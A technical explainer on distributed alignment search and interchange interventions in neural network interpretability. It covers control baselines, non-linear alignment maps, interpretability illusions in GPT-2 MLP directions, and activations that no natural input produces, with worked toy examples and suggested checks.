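The control with arbitrary words is at a disadvantage because the model is unlikely to produce "dog" or "give" in these sentences. Flipped labels avoid this problem because they use the same two continuations as the original task. But if the base and source always have different correct answers, the flipped label is the answer the model already favours for the base. The control then measures how much a trained swap can strengthen an existing answer, rather than how well it can create a new link.

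Subtracting the control score can also penalize a real variable. If a network stores number along a single direction, a search with arbitrary labels may find that direction too and use it to produce "dog" and "give". The control score is then high partly because the variable exists, so a small difference between the two scores is only weak evidence against a subspace. Researchers should report both scores.

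### How much a low-rank edit can add

LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, shows how much such an edit can do when it fills the subspace with a learned linear function of the current activation instead of the source's values:

$$h^* = h + R_1^\top (W h + b - R_1 h).$$

Editing the AND network along one direction is enough to change its task. The output is $O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, so it depends only on the sum of the two hidden neurons. Let $R_1$ be the row (0.71, 0.71), which points along that sum, and let the learned function $0.42\,h_1 + 0.91\,h_2 + 0.92$ replace the value along $R_1$. The edited network gives about −0.5 for (false, false) and +0.5 for (true, false) and (false, true), so it computes OR instead of AND.

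DAS is more constrained because the new contents of the subspace must come from the source run. It only selects which differences between the two runs reach the later layers. But training fits that selection to the labels, and the results on wide untrained networks show that this can be enough to raise IIA.

### What happens without the linear restriction

DAS normally considers only linear subspaces, although the definition of the intervention allows other invertible maps. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network $\phi$, which can bend the activation space but still allows the original activation to be recovered exactly. The swap becomes

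$$h^* = \phi^{-1}\big((I-D)\,\phi(h_b) + D\,\phi(h_s)\big),$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. Setting $\phi(h) = Rh$ gives ordinary DAS.

In an untrained equality network with 16 neurons per layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for both equalities, where chance is 50%. The map had probably learned to do much of the comparison itself, since the test used new random vectors and it could not have succeeded just by memorizing its training pairs.

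The language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level variable records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues swapped half the dimensions at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The non-linear map reached 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the map could still align them with the algorithm after training, with lower accuracy.

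In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear representations here, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

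An experiment with a known correct answer gives clearer evidence. The task combines three equalities $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two algorithms give the same output:

$$(a \land b) \lor (b \land c) \;=\; b \land (a \lor c).$$

Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the algorithm on the left and another follow the one on the right. They then froze both networks and tested each against both algorithms. The table shows the approximate IIA in the second layer.

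| Network trained to follow | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1.00 | nearly 1.00 |
| Left | Right | 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| Right | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right | Left | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With linear maps, the score shows which algorithm each network was trained to use. But the rival algorithm scores about as high when the maps are non-linear, so we can't tell from a high score which one the network follows.

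### The theorem and the replies to it

Sutter and colleagues also prove that if a network solves a task, any algorithm for that task can be aligned with it with perfect IIA. The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that no two inputs produce the same activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

When a combination arises only from a swap, the map in the proof sends it to an activation from which the later layers give the required answer. The swap can therefore succeed through states that no real input produces. The same problem arises for linear subspaces with dormant directions.

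The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. In the trained equality network, the non-linear map for the first object stayed at about 50%. With only 1,000 training swaps, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the map was too small. The network places some inputs with the same two equality values extremely close together, which makes their objects hard to separate. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they don't solve their tasks, but the search still found good alignments in them.

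Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, a physical system implements almost any computation. They keep a broad definition of implementation, since even a contrived map gives an experimenter control over the network. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs and after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help with either.

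One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the non-linear alignment with the untrained 410-million-parameter model disappeared. In the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map still scored fairly high. This difference between the trained and untrained models had not appeared when new test sentences reused names from the training sentences.

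Generalization alone, however, can't show that the search has found a real variable. The random vectors in the equality test were always new, and the untrained network still scored over 80%, because a flexible map that learns to compare vectors can also generalize. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, which is true for the first object but not for the two equalities or the order of the names.

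Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted way to do that. People who studied probes faced the same problem and did not solve it.

### What linear maps miss

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss a highly non-linear variable. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found an example, which they call an "onion" representation, in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, the network stores which symbol occurred as a direction in its state, and where it occurred as the magnitude along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, the network stores both positions along the same line.

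A small example shows why DAS can't isolate a position in such a network. Suppose the symbols A and B have perpendicular directions, the first position has weight 1, and the second has weight 0.5. The sequence AA is (1.5, 0), BB is (0, 1.5), and BA is (0.5, 1). To replace only the first symbol of AA with the first symbol of BB, the swap has to add (−1, 1) to the base, which is two thirds of the difference between source and base. An orthogonal projection can keep a vector whole, remove it, or keep a part that points in another direction. It can't shrink the difference to two thirds of its length and keep its direction, so no linear swap gives the exact result.

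Even so, the correct edit just subtracts A's vector and adds B's, scaled by the weight of the first position. Momeni and colleagues found that this kind of edit outperformed subspace swaps in their network that repeats English words. They also found that the onion account was incomplete, because a sound's direction rotates as its position changes. They call the refined version a "spiral" and report that its advantage over the onion comes from the rotation itself, not the extra parameters.

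This non-linear hypothesis gives the search less freedom than DAS does. The spiral's scaling function has 896 parameters, and training the vectors for all 42 speech sounds brings the total to about 11,600, compared with 32,640 free parameters for a full rotation of the network's 256-dimensional state. Researchers can therefore test a specific non-linear encoding without a map flexible enough to fit almost anything.

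A linear map is enough for some curved representations. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle, and a two-dimensional subspace can contain the whole circle.

### A minimum set of controls

A DAS study that claims to have found a variable should include at least these controls:

1. Swap random subspaces of the same size at the same site, preferably chosen from the directions along which the activations vary.
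2. Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same data, sites and number of seeds. Compare the result with always giving the most common label as well as with doing nothing.
3. Repeat the search on the trained network with flipped or arbitrary labels, and report the control score next to the real one.
4. Freeze the learned subspace and test it on new vocabulary, new templates and, if possible, new answer words.
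5. Test at least one rival high-level model with the same kind of map and the same amount of training. If the map is non-linear, report the linear score too, and check whether the method can identify the correct algorithm in a network trained to follow it.

Running either the second or third control over the full sweep doubles the number of searches. In the earlier estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters, one 16-dimensional search takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, so running both controls with three seeds at the selected site would add about four hours to a 206-hour sweep. But this would compare the best real score from many sites with control scores from only one. A fair comparison needs either a control sweep of the same size or a new test of the selected subspace on separate data.

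## Subspaces that act through directions the network does not normally use

A learned subspace can work on new words and templates and still change the output through a route the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how this can happen and reported an example in GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues, who included the developers of DAS, disputed their interpretation in 2024. The two groups got similar numbers from GPT-2 but disagree about when a swap counts as an explanation.

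### One direction that varies and another that acts

Swapping activations along a single direction changes the output only if the base and source activations differ along that direction and later layers respond to it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can have these two properties for unrelated reasons.

A disconnected direction has no effect on the output at any value, though it may differ between base and source. A dormant direction hardly differs between real inputs, so swapping it does almost nothing, but the output would change if it took an unusual value. Let $n$ be a disconnected unit vector and $d$ a dormant one perpendicular to it, and combine them:

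$$v = n\cos\alpha + d\sin\alpha .$$

If base and source differ by $\delta$ along $n$ and not at all along $d$, they differ by $\delta\cos\alpha$ along $v$. The swap adds that amount of $v$ to the base, which changes the dormant direction by $\delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This change is largest, at $\delta/2$, when $\alpha$ is 45 degrees. The swap has turned a difference that does not affect later layers into a change that does. Swapping $n$ or $d$ alone would not have changed the output. The DAS loss depends only on the output, so it does not penalize a direction like $v$ that combines the two.

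### A network with three hidden neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. Its first weights are (1, 0, 1) and its second weights are (0, 2, 1), so

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The table shows swaps from the source $x = 5$ into the base $x = 1$.

| Direction swapped | Activation after the swap | Output |
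|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_3$ combined, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues call $h_3$ faithful and the combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ illusory, but both give the right output for every pair of inputs. They concede that the distinction depends on the choice of axes. We can rotate the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes an axis and the network copies the input to it and reads the output from it, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant.

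They argue that the choice of axes is less arbitrary in a transformer, where MLP layers and attention heads do different kinds of work. To make an illusory MLP direction look faithful, a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the rest of the residual stream.

### The test on GPT-2

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on the layer's output.

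Makelov and colleagues used the sentences about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but an earlier study of the circuit found that it contributes little.

The researchers trained one DAS direction in this MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. They split each direction into a disconnected and a connected part and swapped each part as its own subspace. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the correct name that each swap removed.

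| What the swap replaced | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the disconnected part reduces the MLP direction's effect by about 70%, although that part can't influence the output by itself. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the calculation above predicts. The residual-stream direction loses only about 10% of its effect.

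The split is less exact in the residual stream, where no direction is disconnected from all later layers. The researchers therefore counted a part as connected only if the three main name-copying heads read it, though other heads can respond to the rest. But two other results support the learned direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts those heads' attention between the names. The heads already known to write the position were also the only components whose output along the learned direction differed between the two name orders.

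The MLP might have encoded the position in a larger subspace that a single direction captures badly. To test this, the researchers trained 100-dimensional subspaces. Swapping them removed 62% of the preference in the MLP and 190% in the residual stream. The researchers then split every basis vector into its two parts and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace that contains them all. The effect fell to 17% in the MLP but was 200% in the residual stream. The larger MLP swap has less effect because each part now takes its own source value, so a difference along one part can't change the activation along the other.

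Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This change had a stronger effect than the direction in the trained MLP. The effect therefore depends on where the layer sits. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it, because the hidden neurons vary with whatever is in the residual stream and the output weights can write in almost any direction.

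### What the reply disputes

Wu and colleagues consider the MLP result a failed search because the swap flipped only 4.2% of answers. Their own searches reached an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so a researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP. They also object that the logit-difference score can be high when a model barely prefers one name. But GPT-2 starts out preferring one name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log odds, leaves about 6.5 to 1.

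The problem may not always show up as a low IIA. Makelov and colleagues also trained MLP directions in GPT-2 XL to change recalled facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Swapping along these directions often changed the answer, but swapping only the connected part or the whole MLP activation did not. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it could simply deliver the source's answer. The experiment therefore shows that a dormant route can flip answers, but not that a direction trained on many facts would do so on new ones. Makelov and colleagues also show that every such swap has an equivalent small edit to the MLP's weights, so a successful edit isn't good evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

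Wu and colleagues object more generally that there is no reason to expect activations to vary only along connected directions. Inputs cause variation in many directions, and a real variable may lie partly along some that later layers do not use. A disconnected part is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt a subspace.

But the 2023 test allows for this. Let $v = an + br$, where $r$ is a connected unit vector, and suppose that base and source differ only along $v$, by $\delta$. Swapping $v$ adds $\delta v$, of which only $\delta b\,r$ affects later layers. The two runs differ by $\delta b$ along $r$, so swapping $r$ alone also adds $\delta b\,r$. The two swaps therefore have the same effect, however large the disconnected part $an$ is. Swapping $r$ alone has a smaller effect only if the rest of the difference between the runs points the other way along $r$, so that the runs differ less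 along $r$ than the change made by swapping $v$.

### The toy calculation

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful. The connected part of $h_3$ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). In the example above, base and source differ by (4, 0, 4), and the dot product of this difference with the connected part is 0.8. Wu and colleagues add 0.8 times the connected part to the base and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect seems to depend on the disconnected part.

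This calculation uses a vector that is shorter than the length of 1 the swap formula requires. Makelov and colleagues swap the subspace that the connected part spans. With the vector rescaled to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the supposed illusion completely, although a footnote in the reply says it would make the illusion larger.

The corrected calculation doesn't support the test either, because the supposedly illusory direction also passes. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part, up to length. Swapping that part gives 5 whichever direction we start from, so the test can't distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory one in this network. It can in GPT-2 because the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, and different directions can have different connected parts.

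### An illusion, or two signals that cancel

Makelov and colleagues also discuss another possible interpretation of the GPT-2 numbers. The MLP may contain two subspaces, the directions $n + d$ and $n - d$ in the earlier notation, that both carry the name's position but have opposite effects. Copying the whole activation changes both, so their effects cancel, while the learned swap changes only one.

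Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. The directions exist even with random MLP weights, and strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. Most known circuits use only a few components, so it would also be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task. Wu and colleagues would see well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

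Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a direction can also be partly dormant. Suppose the inputs change the activation along one direction, and the output responds to another at an angle $\theta$ to it. To a first approximation, the most effective single direction lies halfway between them, and its effect relative to copying the whole activation is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees. It is 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle they measured at the last activation before the output in tasks with two possible answers. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, copying everything has less and less effect, and the halfway direction becomes the mix of disconnected and dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe. A loss that rewards larger effects can therefore lead the search to favor a partly dormant direction even when the site carries the variable.

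Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through it. This removes the bypass that the MLP had, but it isn't a complete safeguard. Tanyel and Ayvaz found residual-stream sites where a DAS direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of these changes were small, and they occurred largely through attention, since the edited activation could make the network attend to a token it would otherwise have mostly ignored.

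### Activations that no input produces

The reply says that, by construction, interchange interventions yield only activations that inputs can produce. The three-neuron network is a counterexample. Its inputs produce only activations of the form $(x, 0, x)$, but replacing $h_3$ in $(1, 0, 1)$ with its value from $(5, 0, 5)$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces.

Satchel Grant and colleagues show how general this is in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is about $1.41r$ from the origin. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the swapped axes contains the result of every possible swap.

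To measure the departure in practice, Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with natural ones that have the values the edit was supposed to produce. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural activations. The distance exceeded this baseline for boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task, and also for edits that add a difference of averages and edits that reconstruct activations with a sparse autoencoder.

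Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if adding it to natural activations never changes what later layers compute. But a departure that doesn't change the final output may still change an intermediate layer, so whether it is harmless can depend on which of the two a claim is about.

A departure from natural activations is harmful if it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a network has four inputs and three hidden units, and it answers "A" if any unit is active. One unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$, with negative results set to zero. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and both leave this unit at zero. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This changes the answer to A, as intended, but only because this unit is now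 at 0.5, while the two units that normally signal A are at zero.

Such an edit can also have effects that the experiment misses. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, that depends on a separate context value. With their weights, the edited network switches to C once the context value exceeds 0.75, while the unedited network never gives C when that value is below 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low context values would see a perfectly successful edit.

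### Training the swap to stay close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is the penalty mentioned earlier, which at a small weight brings swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA much. If a swap should leave the network with certain values of the high-level variables, they average natural activations that already have those values, and call the result $h_{CL}$. For a swapped activation $\hat h$, the penalty is

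$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

and training adds it to the usual loss with an adjustable weight. On the price task, few of the existing prompts had the required combination of values, so the researchers generated a matching prompt for every swap.

A second version applies the penalty only inside the aligned subspaces and doesn't need the output loss. Grant and colleagues tested it on a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes. The distance from natural activations along the relevant dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA was above 0.99 for both. The new version also did better when trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the test group. Those runs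 included three kinds of training, so other differences between the methods may explain part of the correlation.

In the three-neuron network, this penalty would favour neither of the disputed directions. The natural target for the swap above is (5, 0, 5). Swapping $h_3$ gives a point 4.0 away from the target, swapping the combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives a point 4.9 away, and swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches it exactly. This last direction is the one along which the activations vary, and it includes the disconnected neuron $h_1$. This fits Wu and colleagues' point that a good alignment can include directions that have no effect.

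Grant and colleagues partly acknowledge the penalty's limits. The penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. Its targets also come from the high-level model, so they will be wrong if that model is wrong.

### Checks for a particular subspace

The following checks apply to a subspace that has already been trained. None is conclusive alone, because each warning sign has another possible explanation.

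| Check | Warning sign | Other explanation or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation at the same site | The learned swap works but the full copy has no effect | Two real signals may cancel |
| Swap only the connected part, rescaled to length 1 | Most of the effect disappears | The split is exact only where the disconnected directions are known |
| Project natural and swapped activations onto the connected part | The swapped values lie far outside the natural range | The loss may have pushed a real variable too far |
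| Add the departure from natural activations to many other activations | The output changes | The check covers only the contexts tried |
| Freeze later attention patterns at their base values | The learned swap loses its effect but the full copy keeps it | A real variable may also act through attention |
| Find the components that write to the subspace | None writes different values when the variable changes | This requires some knowledge of the circuit |

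The full copy is the easiest check because it involves no training, but the base and source must match in every variable except the one being tested. Otherwise, copying everything should give a different answer from swapping one variable. For the lower-bound check in Alpaca, a researcher would choose pairs in which both prices are below their upper bounds. The full copy and the learned swap should then give the same answer.

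Huang and Hahn defend their own swaps partly on the grounds that their method minimizes the dependence between subspaces, while the illusory split produces two subspaces that depend strongly on each other. In the three-neuron network, the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 exactly determines the component along (−1, 1, 0)/√2. But $h_1$ and $h_3$ also determine each other, since both equal $x$, so strong dependence may also mean that the network holds two copies of a variable.

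If the full copy works and the learned swap has a larger effect, a researcher can retrain the subspace with a different target. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained subspaces inside the network with a squared-error loss, the swap's effect ended near the full copy's when they used the full copy's effect as the target, and above it when they used the effect of changing the whole input. If the full copy does nothing on well-matched pairs, the learned swap shows that the direction can control the output, but other evidence is needed to show that the network normally uses it, such as a demonstration that two signals cancel.
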